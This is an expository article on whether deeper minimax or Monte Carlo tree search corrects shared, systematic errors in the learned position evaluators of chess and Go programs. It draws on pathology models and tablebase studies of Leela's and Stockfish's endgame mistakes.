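# Whether deeper search corrects systematic blind spots in learned position evaluators

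## How game programs combine a learned evaluator with search

A program that plays chess or Go well has two parts, an evaluator and a search. The evaluator is a function that takes a position and estimates who will win, or by how much, without trying out any moves. The search plays moves and replies forward on an internal board and applies the evaluator to the positions it reaches. A program could rely on search alone if it could follow every line of play to a mate or a draw, but Marsland's *The Anatomy of Chess Programs* (1997) notes that the number of positions is astronomical. For Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about 10^172 possible states. The search therefore has to stop before the end of the game, and the program uses the evaluator's estimate in place of the true result.

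Until the late 2010s, most chess programmers wrote the evaluator by hand as rules about material, pawn structure and king safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced those rules with a deep neural network that learned from games against itself. In 2020 Stockfish, the free program that now dominates engine tournaments, adopted a much smaller network called an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). The design came from computer shogi (Japanese chess), and *PAWN* (2026) credits it with bringing learned evaluation into the older style of search.

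Learned evaluators are very good on average. Even without search, the network in KataGo, the strongest open Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Yet some networks misjudge whole families of positions, and the obvious remedy is to search further. Whether that works, and how much search it takes, depends on what the evaluator outputs and how the search uses it.

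### What the evaluator supplies and how it learns

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero ("Leela", a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero for chess) each use a single network with two main outputs. The value estimates the game's outcome from the current position, often on a scale from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. The policy prior gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search.

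Both outputs come from self-play. The program plays itself, searching at each turn, and the positions from those games become training data with two labels: the final result z, and π, the share of the search that went to each move. Training then adjusts the network to make a loss as small as possible. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give AlphaZero's as

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

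Here v is the network's value, p its policy prior, θ its weights and c a small constant. The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game. The second pulls the prior towards the moves the search favoured, so the next network starts with roughly the move preferences that the previous search produced. The last term only keeps the weights from growing large.

The network's value output gets less training signal than its policy output. Wu (2020) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a whole game yields only one noisy win or loss, so his program KataGo also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Even so, every label comes from games the program played against itself. The paper's main training run produced about 4.2 million of these games, and a type of position that hardly ever came up in them had little chance to shape the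 network.

Stockfish's evaluator is a shallow network that takes less than a microsecond per position on an ordinary processor and returns one number, with no policy prior. It learns from scores that other searches or networks have already given to positions. Maharaj and colleagues describe the early version as trained to predict what Stockfish's hand-written evaluation would return after a search of moderate depth, so the evaluator itself captures some of the benefit of search. For version 14, the Stockfish developers mixed billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. They dropped the hand-written function in Stockfish 16.1, and the network in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Training on these scores can presumably pass Leela's misjudgements on to Stockfish.

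Stockfish still reports its evaluations in pawns, but 1.0 no longer means one extra pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and 0.0 means a near-certain draw. A reading of +3 in a position that neither side can win is therefore a gross error, even if one side has extra material.

### Minimax and alpha-beta search

Stockfish searches by minimax. Suppose White can play A or B, and the program looks two plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Black has two replies to A, and the evaluator scores the resulting positions +0.5 and +3.0 from White's side. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +0.5. White then plays whichever of A and B is worth more. The program computes the minimax value by repeating this from the last ply back to the first, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's.

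Alpha-beta search skips much of that work and still gives the same answer as plain minimax. Suppose the first reply to B leads to a position worth −1.0. Black can now hold White to −1.0 or less after B, and White already has +0.5 from A, so the search can skip the other replies to B. It does this by tracking two bounds, alpha and beta. Alpha is the best value that the side to move has secured so far, and beta is the value above which the opponent would have avoided the position. When a move's value exceeds beta, the search abandons that position. With m moves per position and depth d, *DeepChess* (2017) says the number of positions searched falls from m^d to m^(d/2), which for 30 moves and 8 plies means 810,000 instead of about 656 billion. A program gets near the lower figure only if it tries the best moves first.

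The final value in the example, +0.5, is the evaluator's score for a single position two plies ahead, which the search carried up to the root unchanged.

Real programs skip far more branches than alpha-beta alone would. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. As it does, it drops branches that look poor (pruning), searches doubtful moves less deeply (reductions) and follows forcing moves such as checks further (extensions). These shortcuts are guesses and can miss things. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each ply, and it overlooks some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. Stockfish's *General terms* states that the reported depth has "no simple connection to the actual depth searched". Each pruning rule stops applying beyond a certain depth, so a deeper search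 can later find lines that were skipped. Maharaj and colleagues conclude that with infinite time the engine would converge on the best line.

### One visit of a Monte Carlo tree search

KataGo and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time. Each addition takes one visit, which papers also call a playout or a simulation. A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

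Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of all the positions that the search has so far examined beyond that move, from the viewpoint of the player making it.
- P is the move's policy prior.
- N is the number of visits that have gone through all the moves from this position together, and n is the number that went through this move.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. Wu used 1.1; AlphaZero lets it rise slowly as the search goes on.

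The walk ends when the chosen move leads to a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and passes the value back up the path, updating Q and n for every move along it. If the game is over at that point, the program passes up the true result instead. It repeats these visits until the budget runs out, then usually plays the move with the most visits. Its estimate for the root position is the average over the tree.

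The first half of the rule favours moves that have done well so far. The second half is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as n grows. An unvisited move has no average yet, so KataGo uses the value of the position before it, minus a small amount. Wu notes that if all moves had the same Q, visits would spread roughly in proportion to the prior. A move with a prior of one in a thousand would then get about one visit in a thousand, until a visit returned a value high enough to draw more.

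*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) gives figures from Leela for a position where the prior and the value disagree. In an endgame with a queen on each side, Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws. The prior is slightly higher for Qa1 (0.1065 to 0.0974), but the value is much higher for Qg1 (0.3477 to 0.0067). If c = 1.1 and sixteen visits have been made, including one to each of these moves, the selection rule gives Qa1 a score of 0.0067 + 0.2343 = 0.241 and Qg1 a score of 0.3477 + 0.2143 = 0.562. Unless a third move scores higher, the next visit goes to Qg1 despite the faulty prior. If the value had also been wrong, the rule would not have corrected it at this stage.

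Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) values a position by averaging the evaluations from the lines it has searched, whereas minimax uses the value of the best line. As MCTS visits the best replies more often, its average moves towards the minimax value, but it still includes the poorer lines searched earlier.

### Why visits and plies do not convert

The number of visits counts additions to the search tree and doesn't determine the length of its lines, which is measured in plies. A thousand visits might build a narrow line forty plies long or a wide tree three plies deep, depending on the priors and values found during the search. Stockfish's depth is the number of the current round of iterative deepening, and the amount of work each round takes varies with the position.

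Position counts also can't be compared directly across the two designs, because each position takes a different amount of computation and adds a different amount of playing strength. Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, while Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Maharaj and colleagues ran Stockfish and Leela, one chess program of each design, from the same position, one move into a composed puzzle with a forced mate. Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions and Stockfish after about 500 million. From the puzzle's starting position, however, only Stockfish found the winning first move. A fair test of more search keeps the program and the position fixed and increases the amount of search, measured in that program's own unit.

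### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, which never move. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both in the same move. The ko rule forbids a player to recapture a single stone immediately if that would restore the previous position, since the players could otherwise repeat the captures forever. The game ends when both players pass, and each player scores one for every point they occupy or surround. The second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points.

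Three kinds of draw in chess matter for search. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. A player can claim a draw by repetition when a position occurs for the third time. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Tablebases hold the exact outcome under perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, so researchers can check a program against them.

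### Scattered errors and blind spots

Every evaluator makes errors, where the error on a position is the evaluator's value minus the true value. Errors are scattered if they fall in both directions and average out to about zero over any group of positions that share a feature. A blind spot is a group of positions that share a feature and that the evaluator misjudges in the same direction. Examples of such features are ring-shaped groups in Go and fortresses in chess (defensive set-ups that the side with more material cannot break). The difference between scattered errors and blind spots matters because looking ahead from a position with such a feature often leads to more positions with it.

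A program's playing strength is poor evidence that it has no blind spots. Ratings measure average performance, and positions that seldom arise in ordinary games barely affect the average. Wang and colleagues contrast average performance with the worst case, which an opponent who knows the weakness can deliberately cause.

### Repairing the move, the value or the result

More search can correct a program's choice of move, its estimate of a position's value, or the result of the game. A position from Haque and colleagues shows how these can differ. White has a pawn one step from promotion against a rook, and must move the king. Kd3 and Kd5 both win, but Kc3 only draws. Leela's network gives the position after Kc3 a value of 0.91 and the one after Kd3 a value of 0.85. An estimate of White's position before the move, built from such values, correctly indicates a win. However, the search chooses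 Kc3 until about 12,000 visits, when it switches to a winning move. The result of playing Kc3 depends on the opponent, since perfect defence draws but a weaker opponent might still lose.

A program can choose a correct move at every turn and still fail to win. Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it changes the outcome under perfect play, so a program could keep a winning position without getting any closer to mate until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. They left open how often this happens.

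A program can also play acceptable moves for a long time before a wrong evaluation leads it to make a bad one. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recounts a 2008 game between Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka, a leading program of the time with a hand-written evaluator. The position was blocked, Rybka had more material, and a draw by repetition was available. Rybka evaluated the position as better for itself, so it avoided the repetition, eventually by making a bad move, and lost.

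## When looking ahead removes an evaluator's error and when it keeps it

Searching ahead replaces one evaluation of the current position with many evaluations of later ones. This helps if the evaluator's errors on those later positions are largely independent, meaning that misjudging one position makes it no more likely to misjudge the neighbouring ones. A wrong value in one line then tends to be compared with a right value in another. Search doesn't help if the errors are shared, as in a blind spot, because the evaluator then makes the same mistake in all the later positions.

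### One small tree, two kinds of error

Suppose White moves, Black replies, and each player has two moves to choose from, so the search tree ends in four positions, called leaves. Suppose also that Black wins from every position in the tree. The evaluator labels each position either "White wins" or "Black wins", and it mislabels one position in ten.

With independent errors, the chance of a wrong answer at the root depends on the depth as follows.

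- At depth 0 the program evaluates the root directly and is wrong with probability 0.10.
- At depth 1 it evaluates the two positions after White's moves. White takes whichever looks won, so one error is enough, and the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- At depth 2 it evaluates the four leaves. Black takes whichever reply looks won for Black, so a White move only looks winning if the evaluator is wrong about both leaves behind it, which has probability 0.1² = 0.01. White has two moves, so the root is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02.

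Searching to depth 1 is worse than not searching because only White has chosen a move, and that choice favours positions the evaluator overrates for White. Black's replies then remove most of these errors, and another two plies bring the figure down to about 0.0008.

Now suppose that the errors are shared, so that the evaluator misjudges every position in one tree out of ten and none in the other nine. The root's value is then wrong with probability 0.10 at every search depth. Black's replies can't remove the error, since they all lead to leaves with the same wrong value.

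Real evaluators presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. If an evaluator misjudges the whole tree in 5% of cases, and independent errors in the remaining cases bring its total error rate to 10%, the root is wrong with probability 0.055 at depth 2 and 0.050 at depth 4. Searching deeper doesn't lower this further, because search removes only the independent errors.

The averaging in MCTS has the same limit. Averaging n independent errors reduces the typical error by a factor of roughly √n, so averaging 10,000 evaluations could cut it to a hundredth of its size. But if all 10,000 evaluations are too high by 0.9, their average is also too high by 0.9.

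### When independent errors grow with depth

Independent errors shrank in that tree because Black had more than one winning reply. They can grow in a tree where, whenever the player to move can win, exactly one of the two moves wins.

Suppose White is winning at the root and has two moves, A and B. Move A wins because White is still winning after either Black reply. Move B loses because one Black reply wins for Black, although the other leaves White winning. The evaluator again misjudges each leaf independently with probability 0.10. Move A looks winning if the evaluator is right about both leaves behind it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Move B looks winning if the evaluator is wrong about Black's good reply and right about the bad one, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The root looks lost if neither move looks winning, which has probability 0.19 × 0.91, or about 0.17. Two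 plies of search therefore raise the error rate from 0.10 to about 0.17, and it keeps rising with depth if the pattern continues.

Probability that the value at the root is wrong:

| Plies searched | Black wins everywhere, independent errors | Black wins everywhere, half the error shared | Black wins everywhere, all of it shared | Exactly one winning move, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
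| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Beal's *An Analysis of Minimax* (1980) shows that errors also grow in a much more ordinary model. Every position in the model has b moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The proportion of lost positions, k, is the same at every level. A position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so (1 − k)^b = k. The evaluator misjudges each position independently with a small probability p.

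An error can spread up one ply in two ways. If every move loses, a mistake about any of the b resulting positions makes the position look won, so the chance of error is about bp. If exactly one move wins, a mistake about that move makes the position look lost, and the chance is about p. With two or more winning moves, a single mistake doesn't change the result. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives an error rate of p · bk/(1 − k) after one ply. This is 1.24 times the original rate with two moves per position and 2.82 times with forty, so a four-ply search with forty moves per position would make errors about 63 times as common. Beal called this result disappointing because chess programs clearly played better when they searched deeper.

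Researchers call the effect minimax pathology. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that it also occurs in a playable game, which Judea Pearl had invented to study search algorithms. The board is a grid of squares, each holding a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, and the number on the last square decides who wins. Nau's evaluator counts the 1s, a sensible guide to who will win.

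Nau looked at positions where one move wins and the other loses. With fourteen moves to go, a one-ply search chooses the winning move 60% of the time, and a twelve-ply search 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A thirteen-ply search always chooses correctly because it gets close enough to the end of the game. The evaluator becomes more accurate as the game goes on, and with three moves to go, a one-ply search is right 95% of the time. The twelve-ply search used these more accurate late-game evaluations but still chose the winning move less often than the one-ply search did from the same position.

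### Why chess and Go mostly escape pathology

In Pearl's game the two halves of the board are unrelated. A chess move changes only a small part of the board, so the positions after two different moves are usually similar. Nau tested whether this matters by making a second game with the same board, moves and evaluator, but with related values for related positions. He randomly assigned +1 or −1 to each branch of the game tree, and gave a final square a 1 if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. In simulations with fourteen moves to go, the proportion of correct choices rose from 88% at a search depth of one ply to 98% at twelve.

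Beal gave much the same explanation in *Benefits of Minimax Search* (1982). He changed his model so that, in a fraction of positions, all the moves lead to the same outcome. A player who is winning then often has several winning moves, like Black in the first tree above, and an error about one of them matters less. With sixteen moves per position, search reduces errors once this fraction passes about 0.3. Beal checked the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, for which he had complete data, and found fractions between 0.7 and 0.8.

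According to *Search versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Pearl argued in 1984 that neighbouring chess positions are not similar enough to explain why search works, because few positions are so strong that one bad move can't ruin them. He thought search works because chess is full of traps, which end some lines early. Evaluations close to a trap are more reliable, and a deeper search finds more traps. Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (posted online in 2013) offers experimental support. He ran a program with two evaluators, and pathology appeared only with the one that recognised wins solely at the bottom of the tree, not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

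Lustrek, Gams and Bratko go further in *Why Minimax Works* (2005) and conclude that pathology disappears as long as deeper searches make errors less likely, regardless of the tree's other properties. The improvement presumably has to be fast enough, since Nau's evaluator also improved towards the end of the game. How the program combines values can also matter. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* (1983) describes a method that treats evaluations as probabilities of winning instead of minimaxing them. The method avoided pathology in the games that had it and did about as well as minimax in the others.

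Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tried to unify the explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), using artificial trees, chess endgames and other games and puzzles. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises their findings as showing that pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, neighbouring positions have little in common, and the evaluator can return only a few different values. It isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah. Games decided by parity, such as Nim, may also be vulnerable, because one small change can reverse the winner.

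None of this gives much reason to expect deeper search to correct blind spots. Similarity between neighbouring positions helps against independent errors, but it also makes those positions likely to share errors. A move that changes only a small part of the board will usually leave in place whatever feature causes the evaluator's error.

Beal proposed a "consistency search" that stops at a position when the evaluator's value agrees with the value from a one-ply search. If the two values err independently, each with probability 0.1, both are wrong with probability 0.01, so agreement is a good reason to stop. But if they share an error, they agree on a wrong value and the search stops without correcting it. Beal conceded that the idea "ignores the obvious similarity of all the positions involved".

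### Bias in backed-up values

When evaluations are graded rather than plain wins and losses, minimax also introduces a bias, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high. Suppose White has four equally good moves at the last ply, and the evaluator's value for each is off by +1 or −1 at random. White's best-looking move has an error of +1 unless all four errors are −1, so on average its value is 0.875 too high. If Black chooses between two such positions one ply earlier, the average error falls only to about 0.76.

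Sadikov and colleagues measured this effect in the king and rook against king endgame. They took a database of the exact number of moves to mate in 28,056 positions and added random errors that were equally likely to raise or lower a value. They then ran minimax searches up to 32 plies deep on the corrupted values and compared the results with the true ones.

Search hardly improved the values. For evaluators with moderate errors (a standard deviation below three moves), the typical error fell slightly at best, and for some it grew. After the search, almost all of the values underestimated how many moves White needed to mate. Most of this shift appeared in the first two plies, because White made the last choice and picked the lowest of several noisy estimates.

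However, the shift was roughly the same for all moves, so it did little to change which move looked best. Once the researchers subtracted it, the remaining error fell sharply with search depth. They also had White play out 25,233 positions against perfect defence. When the evaluator's errors were moderate, deeper search brought White's play closer to the optimum until the improvement levelled off. When the errors were larger, White failed to mate within the fifty moves allowed. So with moderate errors, deeper search could improve White's choice of moves even while the reported value stayed wrong or got worse.

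The errors in this experiment were independent by design, and a blind spot is unlikely to shift every move's score by the same amount. Usually some moves lead to the misjudged class of positions and others avoid it. If the evaluator overrates those positions, the program will prefer moves that lead to them, and a deeper search will find more ways to reach them. H. G. Muller makes this point in *Pathology on Game trees* (2010), a discussion on a chess programming forum. His example is a program that values a knight above a rook. It will overrate many bad trades, and the deeper it searches, the more likely it is to find one and play toward it. He gives no experiment, but the argument follows from how minimax chooses moves.

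Deeper search can strengthen play without correcting the evaluator. Levene and Fenner analyse an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a chess program gave random values to the positions at the end of its search. Its play got stronger as it searched deeper, although the values were random at every depth. A plausible reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the program prefers positions where it has many moves, and in chess those are often good positions.

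### What a shared error needs for repair

To correct a shared error, the search has to reach positions outside the misjudged class, or the end of the game, where the rules supply the true result. If the evaluator overrates White throughout the class, search corrects the root value only if Black can force play out of the class whatever White plays. If White can stay inside, minimax assumes that White will, and the root value comes from a misjudged position.

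Suppose Black can force the capture of a White group in nine plies, but the evaluator counts the group as safe until it leaves the board. A full search returns the wrong value at eight plies and the right one at nine. Under minimax, a purely shared error can therefore stay the same size for many plies and vanish at the next. The change is slower in MCTS because the average still includes all the earlier visits. This makes it hard to predict from a series of failed searches whether a slightly deeper one would succeed.

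A chess fortress can be much worse, because the stronger side may be able to keep shuffling its pieces while the fortress holds. The search may then have to continue until the fifty-move rule ends the game, which can take 100 plies, or more if a capture or pawn move restarts the count.

Chess programs have a related problem, which Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. A fixed-depth search can't account for anything that happens just beyond its last ply, and the program may choose moves that push a loss past that point. Suppose a program searches six plies and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. It can give up a pawn with check, which uses up two plies, so the bishop is still on the board when the search ends. The program chooses this line and loses the pawn and then the bishop. Delaying moves can likewise keep a search from reaching the positions that would correct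 an evaluator's error.

The usual remedy for the horizon effect is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth while there are captures or other forcing moves to resolve, and evaluates the position only once it is quiet. This works when the danger is immediate. It helps much less with a blocked pawn structure or a Go group that will die slowly, because those positions already look quiet.

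### How a low policy prior delays the repair

In MCTS, a way out of the blind spot may be only a few plies long and still go unexamined for a very long time. The selection rule adds a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n) to a move's average value, where N counts the visits to the position and n those to the move. Take c = 1 and a correct move with a prior of 0.001 that appears to be worth 0.2 less than the favourite. The favourite has received nearly all the visits, so its own exploration bonus is close to zero. The correct move gets its first visit when its bonus makes up the deficit:

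0.001 · √N = 0.2, so √N = 200 and N = 40,000

That is about ten times the 4,096 visits per move at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo to be well above the best human players. The number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a prior of 0.01 would need only 400 visits and a prior of 0.0001 would need four million.

One visit may be enough if the network recognises that the new position is good. In a blind spot it may not, and the line may need a second unlikely move before the evaluation changes. If that move has the same prior and the same apparent deficit, it gets its first visit only after the position before it has had 40,000. The first move therefore has to collect about 40,000 visits while it still looks 0.2 worse than the favourite:

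0.001 · √N / 40,001 = 0.2, so √N ≈ 8 million and N ≈ 6 × 10^13

Even a billion visits, the scale of the KataGo test described later, would be too few by a factor of more than 60,000. Three such moves in a row would require about 10^32 visits.

The calculation holds the deficit at 0.2 throughout, which is probably its least realistic assumption, because the favourite's value changes as the search explores it. If the search finds a good reply for the opponent, the favourite's average drops and the deficit shrinks. With a deficit of 0.02, the correct move would get its first visit after 400 visits instead of 40,000. A blind spot can prevent the deficit from shrinking, because the evaluator may go on overrating every position that follows the favourite.

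How soon and how often a search visits an unlikely move also depends on the program. With Wu's setting of c = 1.1, the first visit comes after about 33,000 visits, and AlphaZero's rising c would shorten the wait further. In KataGo, the deficit before the first visit depends on the provisional value assigned to unvisited moves, not on the value the network would give the move. Some programs combine the results for a position reached through different move orders, so it can collect visits from several lines. In self-play training, AlphaZero and its successors add random noise to the priors at the root, which gives unlikely moves a chance they might not get in a match.

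The delay also gets much shorter once someone plays the first unlikely move on the board. The program then searches from the new position, where that move's prior no longer matters, and a second unlikely move needs 40,000 visits instead of 6 × 10^13. By then it may be too late, as it arguably was for AlphaGo after Lee Sedol's move 78.

Stockfish has no policy prior, but its pruning and reductions can cause a similar delay when a combination starts with a sacrifice that looks bad. The length of that delay has no equally simple formula.

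## Chess endgames with known answers: how many errors search removes

Real evaluators make both independent and shared errors, but the models in the last section can't show the proportion of each. In chess endgames with few pieces, researchers can directly measure how many errors search removes. They have a program choose a move without search, then with a small search and then with a larger one, and check each choice against a tablebase. A group at the University of Alberta did this in two studies, first with Leela and then with both Leela and Stockfish. Both studies counted wrong moves, so they show how often search corrects the move but reveal little about whether it corrects the position's estimated value or changes the game's result.

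### Leela with three and four pieces

Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nine endgames. In three, a king and a pawn, rook or queen face a lone king. In the other six, each side has a king and one other piece. They generated every legal position, kept one from each set of mirror images, and dropped positions where every move leads to the same result. This left 54,031 positions with three pieces and about 20.6 million with four. Leela chose one move in each position, and a move counted as a mistake only if it changed the outcome under perfect play.

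The experiments used two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the best available up to May 2021, with a rating of 3062 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The weak one had a rating of 1717 and had received only 60 updates since random play. It was also somewhat smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. With each network, Leela chose moves from the policy prior alone (0 visits) and after searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. Computing time limited the search budgets, since the queen-against-queen endgame alone took 30 days across the four settings.

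In three-piece endgames, the strong network made only five mistakes without search, all with king and pawn against king, and searching with 400 visits removed them. The weak network made 568 mistakes without search, of which 13 remained at 400 visits and none at 800.

With four pieces, Haque and colleagues counted these mistakes (the last two rows are sums):

| Endgame (plus kings) | Positions | 0 visits | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
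|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| All six, strong network | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |
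| All six, weak network | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |

The strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of all positions without search, 0.0035% at 400 visits and 0.0004% at 1,600. The weak network's error rate fell from 10% without search to 0.83% at 400 visits and 0.39% at 1,600.

The drop in errors from 0 to 400 visits overstates the effect of looking ahead. At 0 visits Leela does not use the network's value output, and some mistakes disappear as soon as the search compares the values of the positions after each move, as in the queen endgame described earlier, where the prior was higher for Qa1 but the value was higher for Qg1. The steps from 400 to 800 and from 800 to 1,600 visits test the effect of looking ahead more cleanly, because only the amount of search changes.

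With the strong network, each of those doublings removed about 65% of the remaining mistakes. If search had been unable to fix many of the errors, the count should have started to level off, as the error rate did in the small tree with half its error shared. It hadn't by 1,600 visits, although it could still level off at some number below 89 positions.

With the weak network, each doubling of visits removed only about 32% of mistakes. The strong network started with far fewer mistakes and also gained more from each extra visit. Even at 1,600 visits, the weak network made more mistakes in total than the strong one made without search, although it did better in queen against rook and slightly better in pawn against pawn. If the overall trend continued, the weak network would need more than 3,200 visits per move to match the strong network without search.

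### Longer wins and a fifth piece

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by "decision depth" to see which were hard. For a won position, this is the number of plies to mate with best play by both sides. For a drawn position, it is the number of plies in the longest mate that any losing move allows, again with best play.

Without search, the network made mistakes at every depth, including in some very short wins, and it was least accurate at depths with few positions. Such positions were presumably rare in training too, though nobody counted them. After 400 visits of search, rarity and error were no longer linked. In queen against rook, the remaining mistakes were all at high decision depths.

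In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk on the group's work, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) reported that a small search removed every error at decision depths below 35. That can't be true of all the endgames, because a search of 400 visits failed in a queen endgame with a decision depth of 23, and one of 1,600 visits failed in a pawn endgame with a decision depth of 33. The limit of 35 probably applies to queen against rook.

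For a harder test, Haque and colleagues took a random 1% of the positions with queen and rook against queen, which gave 830,716 positions after the same filtering. Using the strong network, Leela chose wrongly in these proportions:

| Visits | Won positions | Drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
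| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

The error rate at 1,600 visits was about 65 times the four-piece average, and each doubling of visits removed only 40% to 46% of the remaining mistakes. Draws were much harder than wins here. In most of the four-piece endgames wins were harder, but in queen against rook the network without search chose wrongly in 2% of draws and only 0.15% of wins.

A long win isn't necessarily difficult. The longest in this endgame takes 131 plies, yet Leela chose a winning move from the first visits onward. Both the policy prior and the value favoured that move, so the search had no error to correct. The distance to mate seems to matter mainly when the evaluator doesn't score positions along the way as winning.

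### Positions still wrong at 1,600 visits

Of the 89 four-piece mistakes left at the largest search budget, 82 came from endgames with a pawn, though these endgames make up only about 71% of the positions. In most cases where the largest search was wrong, the smaller searches and the network without search were also wrong.

Haque and colleagues list 19 four-piece positions where the network's first choice was right and all three searches got it wrong. Seventeen of them are pawn against pawn. In nine of these, the pawns are at least two files (columns) apart, so neither can stop the other from running to promotion. In the other eight, the pawns face each other on the b-file, and the outcome presumably depends on which king reaches them in time. In both groups, the event that decides the game is many plies away.

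One of the pawn races shows why this defeats the search. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's move. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, and the king move Kb3 only draws. The win goes like this:

1. White plays d4 and Black replies g5. Both pawns keep running: d5 g4, d6 g3, d7 g2.
2. White promotes first, with d8=Q, and Black promotes with g1=Q. Each side now has a queen, and White is to move.
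3. White checks with Qd3+. If the black king goes to a1, White mates with Qc3+ and Qb2, so it goes to c1.
4. White checks again with Qc3+. Kb1 allows Qb2 mate, so the king goes to d1.
5. White plays Qa1+. The black king has to leave the first rank (row), and White captures the queen behind it on g1.

If White starts with Kb3, Black's pawn moves first and promotes a ply before White's, so White never gets this series of checks.

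The network's value estimates held back the winning move, d4, even though its prior of 0.356 was slightly higher than the 0.348 for Kb3. The network valued the position after d4 at 0.105 and the one after Kb3 at 0.146, both close to a draw. That was nearly right for Kb3 but badly wrong for d4, which wins. Values along the winning line stayed low until the check on a1 at ply 15, after which they were above 0.99.

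For the first 1,600 visits, the search mostly compared a drawn line with a won line that looked like a draw. At about 2,200 visits it began to reach the positions after the check, and the average for d4 jumped. From 2,700 visits it chose d4. This is the sudden repair the previous section described for a purely shared error, with an exit 15 plies away.

The position with a pawn one step from promotion, where Leela needed about 12,000 visits to reject Kc3, is harder to explain. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4. After Kc3 Black plays Rb6, and if White promotes to a queen, Rc6+ attacks both the king and the queen. White can save the queen only by taking the rook, but Qxc6 is stalemate. Promoting to a rook avoids the stalemate but leaves rook against rook, which is a draw here. With the king on d3 this defence fails, because Rc6 gives no check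 and Black's king can still go to b4 after the capture.

The stalemate is five plies from the root, yet the search needed thousands of visits to find a winning move. The rook sacrifice may well have had a low policy prior, though Haque and colleagues don't report the priors inside the line. They describe the average for Kd3 catching up with the average for Kc3, and they don't mention a sudden drop in the Kc3 average. The search may therefore have corrected its move without giving much weight to the stalemate defence.

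### Right moves that search replaced

The 19 four-piece positions are also cases where search made the choice worse. At 1,600 visits, search had corrected more than 47,500 of the strong network's mistakes and introduced at least 19. The five-piece sample contains another 27 such positions, out of roughly 230 that were still wrong at 1,600 visits.

This happens because the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate, so the choice of move depends increasingly on the average value. If the prior is right but the network misjudges all the positions searched after a move, additional search makes the choice rely on the wrong values instead of the correct prior until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

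In a queen endgame with a decision depth of 23, the winning move Kb5 had a slightly higher prior than the drawing move Kd6 (0.0728 versus 0.0702) but a slightly lower value (0.2707 versus 0.2834). Leela chose Kb5 without search, Kd6 at 400 visits, and Kb5 again at 800. The values deeper in the tree were more accurate than those near the root.

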